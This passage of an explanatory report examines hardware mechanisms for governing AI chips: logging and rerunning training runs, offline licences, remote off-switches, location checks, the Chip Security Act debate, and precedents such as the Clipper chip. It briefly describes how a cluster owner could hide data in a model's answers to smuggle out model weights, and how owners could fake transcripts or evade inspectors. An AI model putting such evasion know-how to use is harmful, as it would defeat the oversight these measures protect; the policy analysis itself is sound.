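The inspector learns little from this, but the operator has to store customers' prompts and the model's replies for as long as the agreement requires. Hackers or courts could then obtain conversations that the provider might otherwise have deleted. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device. They estimate that in the worst case, the owner of a 200,000-GPU cluster could still hide 40 megabits of data per second in the model's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

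### Signed records of the code that ran

Baker and colleagues, three of whom work at the research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. One uses features inside the chip, two use external monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

The on-chip layer begins with secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software signs a certificate for each job, stating, for example, that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. An owner who cannot replace the software may be unable to delete a certificate or avoid making one. A system could also make the chip's continued operation depend on these certificates, which would turn logging into a form of remote disabling.

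The certificates could contain hashes in place of the code and data, but anyone with a copy of a public model can compute its hash and recognise it in the log. An outsider could not identify a private program from its hash, although they could still see from the log how often the owner changed the program and which jobs used it.

The system software also has to find the model and data in the chip's memory even if the owner has disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A bigger difficulty is that the chip must be secure against its own owner. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel and AMD security features in 2024, and they doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

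### Saving parts of the model and rerunning the training

Shavit's 2023 proposal is the origin of the most revealing design. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also saves a hash of the copy for the inspector.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of the whole training run, including the data in order, the settings and copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.
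3. The inspector examines randomly chosen chips and asks the owner for the transcript that explains each saved hash.
4. The owner loads the real transcript into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training and checks that the results are close to the saved copies. It can then test whether the run obeyed the rule.

The inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a forbidden run used a tenth of a company's chips for 30 days, and each chip saved its weights once every 10 days on average. The chance that a chip saved at least one copy is 1 − e^−3, or about 95%, so a randomly chosen chip has a probability q of about 0.095 of holding evidence. To catch the run with probability p, the inspector must examine

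n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips. For a 90% chance, that is 24 chips, whether the company owns 10,000 or 100,000.

If everything in Shavit's proposal works, the inspector learns only whether the training run complied. But the transcript contains nearly everything a rival would need to copy the model, plus any personal information in the training data. The proposal also affects people who never do large training runs. Small runs need transcripts too, because a saved piece of a model does not show how big the run was. Firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers solve this.

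Forgery is another open problem. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same training differ slightly, so the check has to tolerate small differences. Shavit had no proven way to stop a rich opponent from making a false transcript that would pass.

Later work has reduced the storage that parts of the scheme need. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist first publishes a hash of the saved copies. A random draw then selects which stretches of the run to check, and the scientist can delete the rest. At most one pass through the training data, plus the selected stretches, stays on disk. Storing only this much protects privacy much better than keeping the whole transcript.

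The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the model at every update and reruns about 1% of the updates. It made training a model with two billion weights at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma designed it to make AI research easier to trust. It lets a verifier check whether a particular piece of data was in the training set, which helps catch a company that trained its model on the test questions. The same check might let someone who already had a copy of a patient's scan find out which hospital had used it for training.

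### A hospital and an AI laboratory on the same cluster

Suppose a cloud provider owns 4,000 H100s. An AI laboratory rents all of them for 90 days to train a language model. A hospital then rents 16 of them for three days to train a model on patients' scans, and keeps one to analyse new scans. At Shavit's assumed speed, the laboratory's training run could total about 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the old US reporting threshold. The hospital's training run could total about 4 × 10^21, or 1/24,000 of the threshold.

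The chips do not need to record either customer's name, because the provider's bills show who rented which chips and when. The table shows what each log would add.

| Log | Hospital | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and hours | A tiny three-day job, then use that follows the clinic's working day | The size and dates of a major project, which may hint at a product launch |
| Power and other readings | That it trained a model as well as using one | When training ran, stopped and restarted |
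| Traffic | A group of 16 chips; if someone stores the content, the scans themselves | How many chips worked together; if someone stores the content, training data |
| Signed records of code | Hashes, which an inspector could recognise if the hospital started from a public model | Hashes of private code, and how often the code changed |
| Saved weights and transcript | For the inspector, hashes and a result; in storage, the model and the scans | For the inspector, hashes and a result; in storage, the model and the full method for making it |

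A count of total computation could show that a hospital is under a regulator's limit, as long as its work isn't part of a larger run spread across other clusters. The regulator could start with these totals and demand more detailed records only from customers near the limit. This would spare most small customers from handing over those records, but it depends on secure meters.

Shavit makes the owner of the chips responsible for keeping transcripts. In this example, the provider owns the chips, but the scans belong to the hospital. Either the provider would have to hold patients' data for inspectors, or the hospital would have to answer to inspectors itself because it rented 16 chips for three days.

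### Can an inspector learn only whether the owner complied?

Supporters of verification often reply that an inspector could receive only a yes or no. Confidential computing is the main way to do this. The owner and inspector encrypt their data so that only one agreed program, running in a protected part of a particular chip, can use it. The chip then signs the program's result. This lets the inspector test the model without seeing it or showing the owner the tests. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but expect that attackers could break existing versions.

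A zero-knowledge proof does the same job with mathematics. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so nobody has to trust the chip. Liu and Sharma think these proofs are usually too slow for training, and cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. *OVIG* (2026), which presents another system for checking training, also describes them as computationally demanding and hard to use on large models. This may be changing, since Liu and Sharma also cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

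Even a perfect proof hides only the information beyond the answer to the inspector's question. Confirming that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations reveals very little, but an inspector could learn a lot by asking thousands of times whether a given document was in the training data. Shavit's design would let inspectors test the training data as well as the size of the run, for example by looking for code that exploits security flaws.

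The owner and inspector can both examine the program in advance, but Baker and colleagues note that the inspector may need to hide the test questions so the owner can't cheat. They suggest limiting the output to pass or fail and preventing the tests from reading individual weights. A cautious owner would also want a limit on the number of tests.

Because the manufacturer controls the firmware, it also has the most power over which questions the logs are used to answer later, though Baker and colleagues say it may be possible to transfer that authority to the inspector. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips should reject any update to the mechanism unless several countries have agreed to it, which would make it hard for one government to change the question alone. A purely domestic system would have no foreign veto, and chip owners would depend on courts and legislators for protection.

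If the old records still exist, people can also use them to answer new questions without new software. A full transcript can be used to investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the training took place, whereas a signed total is only useful for questions about totals. Deleting most of the transcript, as *SciCheck* allows, protects the owner from such later questions, but an inspector who becomes suspicious a year later may have nothing left to check.

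## How could a chip be disabled from afar, and who would hold that power?

Someone could disable an AI chip remotely by sending it a command to stop. A more reliable method is to design the chip so that it needs regularly renewed permission to run, and then withhold the renewal. In both cases, the power belongs to whoever controls the digital keys that the chip uses to verify commands or permissions. Most designs for disabling AI chips this way are only proposals, and the best-known remote shutdown of equipment that had left its manufacturer involved farm machinery.

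### Five ways to stop or slow a chip

| Method | What it needs | Network connection | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Firmware that obeys a signed order | Yes, when the order arrives | The owner can block it; a thief with the key could stop every connected chip |
| Expiring licence | A usage meter, protected memory and the signer's public key | No; someone can carry the licence in by hand | A lost key, a long outage or a clerical error stops lawful chips; a thief with the key can license smuggled ones |
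| Geofence | A location check joined to a stop or slowdown | Usually, to reach a landmark server | A server failure or slow connection stops a lawful chip; a stolen chip key can hide a smuggled one |
| Throttling | Limits on speed, memory or links to other chips | Not for a fixed limit; otherwise it depends on the trigger | Lawful work runs slowly by mistake; a stolen firmware key can lift the limit |
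| Withheld updates or support | Nothing new, if the product already depends on its maker | No | The effect is slow, and security holes stay open |

Sending a stop command is the simplest way to disable a chip remotely, but the owner could block it. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. Chips owned by a lawful company that leaves its machines connected would be much easier to switch off than those held by a smuggler, who would probably keep them behind a firewall or offline.

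A geofence would automatically disable chips based on an uncertain measurement. The honest owner in Tokyo whose chip failed the strictest version of the IAPS timing check would find that it stopped working. Petrie and colleagues also warn that whoever runs the landmark servers decides which places are allowed, and could shut down a single chip by ignoring its requests. They suggest letting chips trust landmarks run by several countries, or making the requests anonymous, though they concede that an operator could refuse to answer anonymous requests. Nvidia is already gathering the kind of information a geofence would need. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, it announced on 30 November 2026 that foreign cloud companies renting out its data-centre GPUs would have to prove where the chips are.

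Throttling does less damage than disabling a chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe limits that would reduce one function, such as transfers to memory, and leave the rest alone. A throttled chip might still run a model that answers customers' questions but be of little use for training a large one. As with usage logs, it is difficult to tell which work is training.

A supplier can withhold support without adding any new function to the chip. A chip that gets no more firmware updates keeps running, but it stays exposed to any security flaws that researchers discover later. Withholding support works much faster on equipment that needs constant maintenance, or on a chip whose maker has programmed it to stop when an update is overdue.

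### How offline licensing works

The most detailed plan for an expiring licence comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It is called offline licensing because the chip never has to contact the regulator:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, by email or through a website. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
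2. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip and signs it with a private key. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, and checks that the file is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
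4. The chip permanently records the licence number and starts work, subtracting each cycle from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it does no more computing.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use that up in just under a week.

The regulator can therefore disable a chip by not issuing it a new licence. It doesn't have to find the chip or connect to it, and there is no shutdown command for the owner to block. Petrie expects regulators to stop licensing chips that an inspector finds missing. They could also delay licences more broadly if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the mechanism a "controllable pause button" with which governments or international bodies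 could halt large-scale AI development on hardware already in use. In a halt like this, owners would lose the use of their chips without having broken any rule.

Chips would also stop if the regulator fell behind in issuing licences. This is a serious risk if BIS has the job. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* calls the agency "chronically underfunded and understaffed". Longer licences would protect owners from delays, but they would also let a stolen chip run for longer. Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that chips prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

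Very short licences could use up a chip's memory, because the chip must record used licences in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. In the 2024 design, a chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power, so an ordinary power cut would waste part of the owner's licence.

In 2024 Petrie wrote that makers might use a firmware update to add this function to chips they have already sold, and estimated that developers could build a basic version in three months and a more robust one in six. Owners could decline the update, but Petrie suggests ways to pressure them, such as making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Once a chip has the new firmware, a feature called rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling the old version.

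Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite, is a commercial precedent in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. It shows that a company can sell hardware whose functions depend on a digital permission. It is weaker evidence that a licence would stop a determined smuggler, because Intel's paying customers have much less reason to try to bypass the restriction.

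### Who holds the keys?

Offline licensing depends on two private keys, one that the regulator uses to sign licences and one that the chip's maker uses to sign firmware. Petrie thinks the maker should not decide on licences, because it might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. But the maker still has a great deal of power in the firmware version, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. The maker could sign an update that replaces that key with another regulator's or removes the licence check. A government that wanted the system would need companies such as Nvidia to cooperate, and Nvidia publicly rejects kill switches.

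A later design would prevent the maker from changing the lock. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits inside each chip, with the public key permanently wired into them. Each circuit would block an essential function, such as part of the chip's arithmetic, unless it had a recent permission. Someone trying to unlock the chip illegally would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging anything around them. Even 10,000 security circuits, with about 40,000 transistors each, would take up only about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip.

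This would also make mistakes harder to repair. If every copy of the private key were lost, nobody could install a new public key, so the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. For network failures, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But the allowance starts at zero every time the chip is switched on. After a power cut, a data centre would need new permissions for all its chips before it could restart, and a storm that cut the power might also have cut the internet connection.

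Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would let smuggled chips run as if they were legal. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but makes it easier to shut chips down. Suppose five governments can sign licences and each licence needs three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys. But if three governments refuse to sign, only two are left, and every chip stops when its licence runs out. In general, if there are *n* signers and a licence needs *k* signatures, the number of refusals that will stop the chips is

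*n* − *k* + 1

If a licence needs all five signatures, a single government can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only if all five governments refuse, but a single stolen key defeats the system. An owner worried about political shutdowns should want licences to require few signatures and new restrictions to require many. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that any one government could grant and licences that would need a majority or all of them.

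### Rules that can change after the sale

Offline licensing controls whether a chip runs, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) could also control what it runs. The core of FlexHEG is what Petrie and colleagues call the guarantee processor, the same sealed security processor that could keep a chip's exact position private. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned their work.

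The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could read everything going in and out and enforce rules on the spot. For example, it could block a training run above a certain size, require safety tests during training, or prevent a finished model from leaving a group of approved chips. The authorities could change these rules by issuing signed updates. To make sure owners installed them, the processor could stop the chip after, say, three months without an update. The authorities could also change this period.

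Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how this could work without an internet connection. Each licence would name the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, and a chip with an older version would stop until its owner updated it. They estimate that new chips with FlexHEG built in would replace older ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work began. Adding FlexHEG to existing chips could be faster but would probably be less secure.

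The designers, Petrie and colleagues, warn that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and that whoever sets the rules could easily exert great power over the devices. Their main safeguard would require several major states to approve every rule. They also want the design to be open source. They prefer general rules to case-by-case permissions because it is harder to single out one company with a rule that applies to everyone.

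The designers also offer versions that give outsiders less control. One would verify claims about a chip's use but never block anything. In another, owners would bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, perhaps in exchange for a rival doing the same. A third would give every chip a permanent minimum set of permissions, which the designers compare to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips, or popular models already judged safe, could keep running even if a licence expired.

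The main objection is that a system built for changing rules is also easy to repurpose. To impose a new rule on ordinary chips, a regulator might need new hardware, or at least new firmware from a reluctant manufacturer. With FlexHEG, the hardware would already be in place and owners would already have to accept updates. A rule that blocks very large training runs could be expanded to block smaller ones, or to restrict which models a company may run.

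Shared authority slows this down but doesn't permanently prevent it. Petrie and Aarne say that an update could change who approves later updates and how many votes they need. If three of five governments can pass any update, those three could remove the other two from the list of approvers and then lower the threshold to one. The designers suggest requiring more votes for bigger changes, which would help if changes to the voting rules were among those needing the most votes.

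A permanent minimum would be a stronger protection because no later majority could take it away, but nobody could force owners to install repairs for it. If someone found a way to run forbidden work under the minimum permissions, the flaw would remain for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne also find the level hard to set, since a generous minimum leaves little to govern and a very low one is almost the same as having none. Giving regulators flexibility largely means making owners less secure, and no voting scheme completely removes that conflict.

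### Stolen tractors and chipmaking machines

In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN's original report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister), relied on a Ukrainian businessman in the area, who said the thieves shipped the equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not use it because someone had locked it remotely. According to DW, the troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, and the machines' GPS equipment let people track them to the Chechen capital and a nearby village.

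DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment the dealer also sold, said publicly that the machines had been locked. It is less clear who locked them. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, says Agrotek, the dealer, locked them, while The Drive notes that the reports do not identify anyone. So a remote shutdown probably did happen, but the case is poor evidence of how manufacturers decide to use that power.

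It also differs from most of the proposals for AI chips because the machines were stolen from the dealer's own premises, so the lock protected the seller from a thief. A regulator who refused to license a chip would often be acting against the person who had bought it. DW reports that the thieves could still have sold the locked machines for parts, and that some experts thought hackers could get them running again.

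The Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that ASML could shut down its machines at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, if China invaded. The version in the Bangkok Post attributes this to anonymous sources, who said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Neither report describes ASML ever using this ability.

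ASML has considerable power over these machines even without a remote switch. The same sources said that EUV machines soon stop working without the company's spare parts. According to an internal ASML presentation, reported by Bloomberg and described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report*, the 314 machines in operation constantly communicate with the company. Customers also can't take one apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help. The presentation was part of ASML's reply to US suspicions that a machine had reached China, so the company had a reason to emphasise its control.

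Governments have tried to use this dependence after equipment has been sold. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the United States was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China. An AI chip needs far less maintenance than a lithography machine, so withdrawing support would hurt its owner more slowly. An expiring licence would make the chip similarly dependent on outsiders by design.

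### What could an owner do about a shutdown?

The technical proposals mostly leave the chip owner's rights for others to define. Petrie did not specify in 2024 who should make licensing decisions, and in 2025 treated the question as out of scope. O'Gara and colleagues call issuing licences primarily a policy question. It is reasonable for engineers to leave these questions open, but a law would have to settle them before anyone turned the system on.

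Burga comes closest to legal text, with a draft rule that would reward more secure chips. Companies in certain countries could import up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if BIS had certified the chips as highly secure. A chip could qualify by reporting its location, or by slowing down sharply in a forbidden place, for example after losing its operating licence. BIS could withdraw a chip model's certification at its discretion if the security features no longer met the standard. The draft clauses do not give the chip's owner a right to notice, an appeal or compensation.

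A government can also order a shutdown without any special function in the chip. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down certain AI models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A company that received such an order would know about it and could try to challenge it in court before complying, though the fines would make that risky. When a licence expires, by contrast, the machine stops before the company can dispute the decision.

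A law could partly correct this by requiring the regulator to explain any refusal in writing several weeks before the current licence expired. That requirement would not suit licences lasting only days, since an appeal would normally take longer. The regulator could keep renewing them until the appeal was over, except in an emergency. Legislators would then have to define an emergency and limit how long a shutdown could last without a hearing.

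Owners would also need proof of what the regulator had or had not done. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature shows that someone signed an update, but it is difficult to show that they did not sign one. The same is true of licences, so a dated receipt for each application would let an owner show that a chip had stopped because the regulator had not answered.

Winning an appeal would not restart the chip unless someone signed a new licence. A court could order the regulator to sign one, or an appeals body could hold its own key for signing temporary licences. The second option would be quicker, but it would add another key that could be stolen. That option might matter most to foreign owners, who could otherwise have to fight a US agency in a US court while their chips sat idle.

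If a cloud provider rents out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a mistaken ten-day shutdown would cost it $480,000 in rent. Its customers, who might have no part in the dispute and no right to appeal, would also lose service. These could include a hospital that uses the chips to analyse scans. Throttling the chips during an investigation, or letting existing customers finish their work, would reduce this harm.

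Some shutdowns would be permanent. The sealed case around a FlexHEG chip could respond to tampering by blowing microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list more violent methods, including a thin layer of reactive particles that would burn the chip when ignited. They warn that even a low rate of false alarms could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An owner whose chip was destroyed by mistake could still only ask for a replacement or compensation.

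## Who objects to built-in controls, and would they make chips less secure?

Nvidia, its trade associations, some security specialists and the Chinese government have all objected to giving outsiders built-in controls over AI chips. Their main security argument is that hackers could take over any function meant for a regulator. An off-switch would be more dangerous in hackers' hands than a location check, because they could use it to shut down the computers of hospitals and companies, whereas a location check would mostly tell them where chips are. Even a secure control might put off foreign buyers who don't believe it is secure.

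### Objectors and supporters

Nvidia has the most money at stake, and its position has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, which Transformer contrasted with reports of smuggling worth $1 billion in three months. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he offered Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, as part of the solution (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had just made that software compulsory for foreign cloud companies that rent out its GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). So Nvidia now accepts some location checks, at least when it runs them itself. Its firmest public objection is to remote shutdown.

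Its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has objected more broadly. The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejects blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms it calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia privately told him the measures were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

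The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members supply everything from chips to AI models, mainly objects to a government mandate. In Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but he would rather Congress gave BIS more money and staff than made verification compulsory. Members of both associations would bear the cost of complying and could lose sales abroad, so they have a reason to stress the difficulties.

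The most detailed security case against built-in controls comes from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit. Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, made a similar case in Tech Policy Press. In a one-sentence blog post, *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, Muffett warns of supply-chain attacks and attacks like Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. The hackers reportedly reached the systems those companies keep for court-ordered wiretaps.

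American civil-liberties groups are largely absent from the debate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the main open-source organisations appear to have made no public statement on chip tracking. They may regard exported data-centre hardware as remote from the people they defend. As a result, much of the privacy case comes from companies that sell chips, which have a commercial interest in the outcome.

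Some critics think the Chip Security Act requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, objects that a company could satisfy one version of the bill with "periodic" inspections. An owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could hide the evidence, so Rehman wants visits at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

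Supporters of the bill include members of Congress from both parties, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Dorsey, who wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, warns that opponents may wrongly describe the bill as requiring GPS tracking or kill switches. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also wrote to congressional leaders to support the bill, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). They would presumably win business if it passed, so both sides have commercial interests.

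### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's case against built-in controls in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He notes that Nvidia's GPUs are used in systems including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. A sudden stop in any of these could injure people. Engineers protect such systems through "defence in depth", layering several safeguards so that no one failure can bring down the whole system. Reber argues that a kill switch would undo this by creating a single point of failure, since anyone who gained control of it could bypass every other safeguard. He adds that a switch wired into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that the owner could not remove.

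Supporters of built-in controls often point to phones. AI Frontiers reports their argument that iPhones already have location functions and that owners can disable a stolen phone remotely. Reber answers that these are optional software features under the user's control, and he compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Phone locks do differ in that owners use them against thieves, whereas a regulator would often use a chip's lock against its owner.

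However, Reber's argument covers less than its title suggests. Reber never mentions location verification or the Chip Security Act, and Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted at the time that the bill would require location checks but not kill switches. A location check that uses a timed ping cannot stop a chip. Some of Reber's examples, such as casino machines and game consoles, would fall outside a rule for export-controlled AI chips, although Tom's Hardware says the bill could cover some high-end consumer GPUs.

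Nvidia's chips also have a single point of failure already. Anyone who stole the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware could write an update that disabled the chips, though they would still have to get it onto the machines. It is therefore fair to judge any new control by how much it adds to that risk.

Reber's test also requires the user's "knowledge and consent". A foreign cloud company that has to run Fleet Intelligence knows about it, but can refuse only by risking its supply of Nvidia chips. The feature is therefore not fully optional by the standard Nvidia set in August 2025.

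### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but let the government decrypt them. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold part of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

With each encrypted call, the phone sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Agents with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the field and listen to the call.

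The receiving chip checked the field so that users couldn't leave it out. But the check was only 16 bits long, so a random field would pass about once in 2^16, or 65,536, tries. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep generating false fields until one passed. The equipment would then encrypt the communication as usual, and the agents would find nothing useful in the field.

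CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* correctly says that this flaw let users shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly says it let unauthorised people in through the backdoor.

Manufacturers did not have to use Clipper, which cost about $16 to $26 a unit, and hardly any did. The Center counts only one commercial phone that contained it. After Blaze's finding, the plan had almost no chance of succeeding, and the government dropped it in 1996. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, also cites Clipper as an argument against the Chip Security Act, but wrongly describes it as a chip meant for all electronic devices.

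Clipper is good evidence that buyers may avoid a product if a government holds a key to it, and that determined users can defeat a control. It is weaker evidence that hackers will exploit such a control, since the flaw Blaze found did not expose anyone's calls.

Another case in CPO Magazine supports Nvidia better. The security company RSA accepted $10 million from the NSA to include a component called Dual EC in some of its products. Dual EC generated random numbers for encryption, but someone who knew a secret behind it could predict them. In 2015, malicious code found in firewalls showed that hackers had altered this backdoor to work with a secret of their own, so that they could use it for spying. CPO Magazine attributes the firewalls to RSA, but Juniper made them. Firmware that a maker can replace is exposed to the same kind of attack if someone gets into the maker's systems.

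The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the Clipper comparison in *The Chip Security Act*, arguing that a ping-based check would need no new hardware, could not read any data, and would be an open process run by companies, whereas Clipper relied on secret algorithms. The point about data matters most, because Clipper existed to expose the content of private conversations. The point about hardware is less reassuring than it sounds, because software is easier to extend than a chip, as well as easier to repair, and the next update could do more than measure distance.

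An off-switch is more like the Clipper chip than a location check is, because its value to the government depends on a secret that would be very dangerous if anyone else obtained it.

| Mechanism | What an authorised outsider gets | What a thief with the relevant key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | The content of private calls | Listen to calls made with that chip |
| Timed location check | A chip's rough position | Make another machine pose as that chip |
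| Stored usage records | Anything from a total to the details of the work | Read the models and data, if the key protects the owner's archive |
| Stop command | The power to switch a chip off | Stop every connected chip that obeys the key |
| Expiring licence | The power to let a chip run, or not | License smuggled chips |

### How risky is a location check?

A location check adds code that answers messages from outside the data centre, which may contain a mistake that hackers can use. The risk is greater if owners have to open their firewalls to landmark servers, as one published outline suggests. It would be smaller if the owner's machine contacted the landmark first, since the landmark could then send its random number over that connection and the firewall could keep blocking connections started from outside.

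The Action Fund replies that modern GPUs already support remote attestation, so a check would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". This is probably true of a software-only update, but the reply doesn't address new software vulnerabilities, which are more likely.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that because Americans and their allies buy the same chips, a hacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where government and military systems are. Hoefer also warns of a global digital footprint that could reveal sensitive places. The danger is greatest if every chip has the function switched on. If the check is a separate program for exported machines, the Pentagon need not install it, but an allied ministry with imported chips might have to. The operator's records would be a target in either case.

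In response to privacy concerns, the Action Fund points out that chip operators already collect readings, such as power consumption and temperature, that can reveal more than a location does. But an operator monitoring its own machines keeps those readings, while a location check sends a result to someone else.

Some of the critics' security objections are really about effectiveness. The Center says that adversaries could easily fake some kinds of location data, and AI Frontiers concedes that someone with highly specialised tools might extract a chip's key. Either would help a smuggler without making an honest owner's chip easier to attack. AI Frontiers also notes that an owner who delays a chip's replies produces a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which is a reason to investigate.

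The Center claims that security mechanisms would slow down AI development because they need extra components and power, but this is unconvincing for pings. If the chip signed one response to the landmark every hour and each signature took 10 milliseconds, signing would take up about three-millionths of the chip's time. The claim applies much better to a sealed case or a separate security processor.

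Trade associations told Congress in 2025 that nobody had validated location verification at a global scale. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it. Both have a point, as prototypes on H100 chips show that the method works but provide little evidence of what hackers would find in a system running on a million machines. A staged introduction, with outside researchers allowed to attack each version, would address the associations' objection better than a long delay or a fixed deadline.

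A well-designed location check would make chips only slightly less secure. A bug in it could still be serious if the code ran with deep privileges on the server, so owners would reasonably want to inspect the code and isolate it from their own work.

### How risky are usage logs and off-switches?

The Action Fund says the bill is about where chips are and "not what they compute", but ITI's Flynn points out that a later version of the bill raised the possibility of workload verification. The Fund's replies cover only location checks, so its assurances about pings would not apply to workload verification.

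A meter that reports a signed total of operations adds about as much risk as a location check. The risk grows with the amount of information stored, and is greatest for full training transcripts and archives of customers' prompts. Hackers could get these records through a weak password on the storage system, without breaking into the chip.

Muffett's comparison with Salt Typhoon fits this case well. American phone companies must be able to carry out lawful wiretaps, so they maintain systems that are useful to spies as well as police. Records that an AI company keeps for inspectors would likewise be useful to its rivals.

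The security objection is strongest against remote disabling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that hackers could exploit a kill switch to make American chips useless, and that people might die if systems that depend on them had no proper backup. Its concern came partly from the Senate's 2025 text, which would have required officials to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Supporters would point out that studying such changes is very different from installing a kill switch.

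The Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofence. The bill would therefore give regulators no mandate for a kill switch, but it would not stop a company from adding one or a later law from requiring one.

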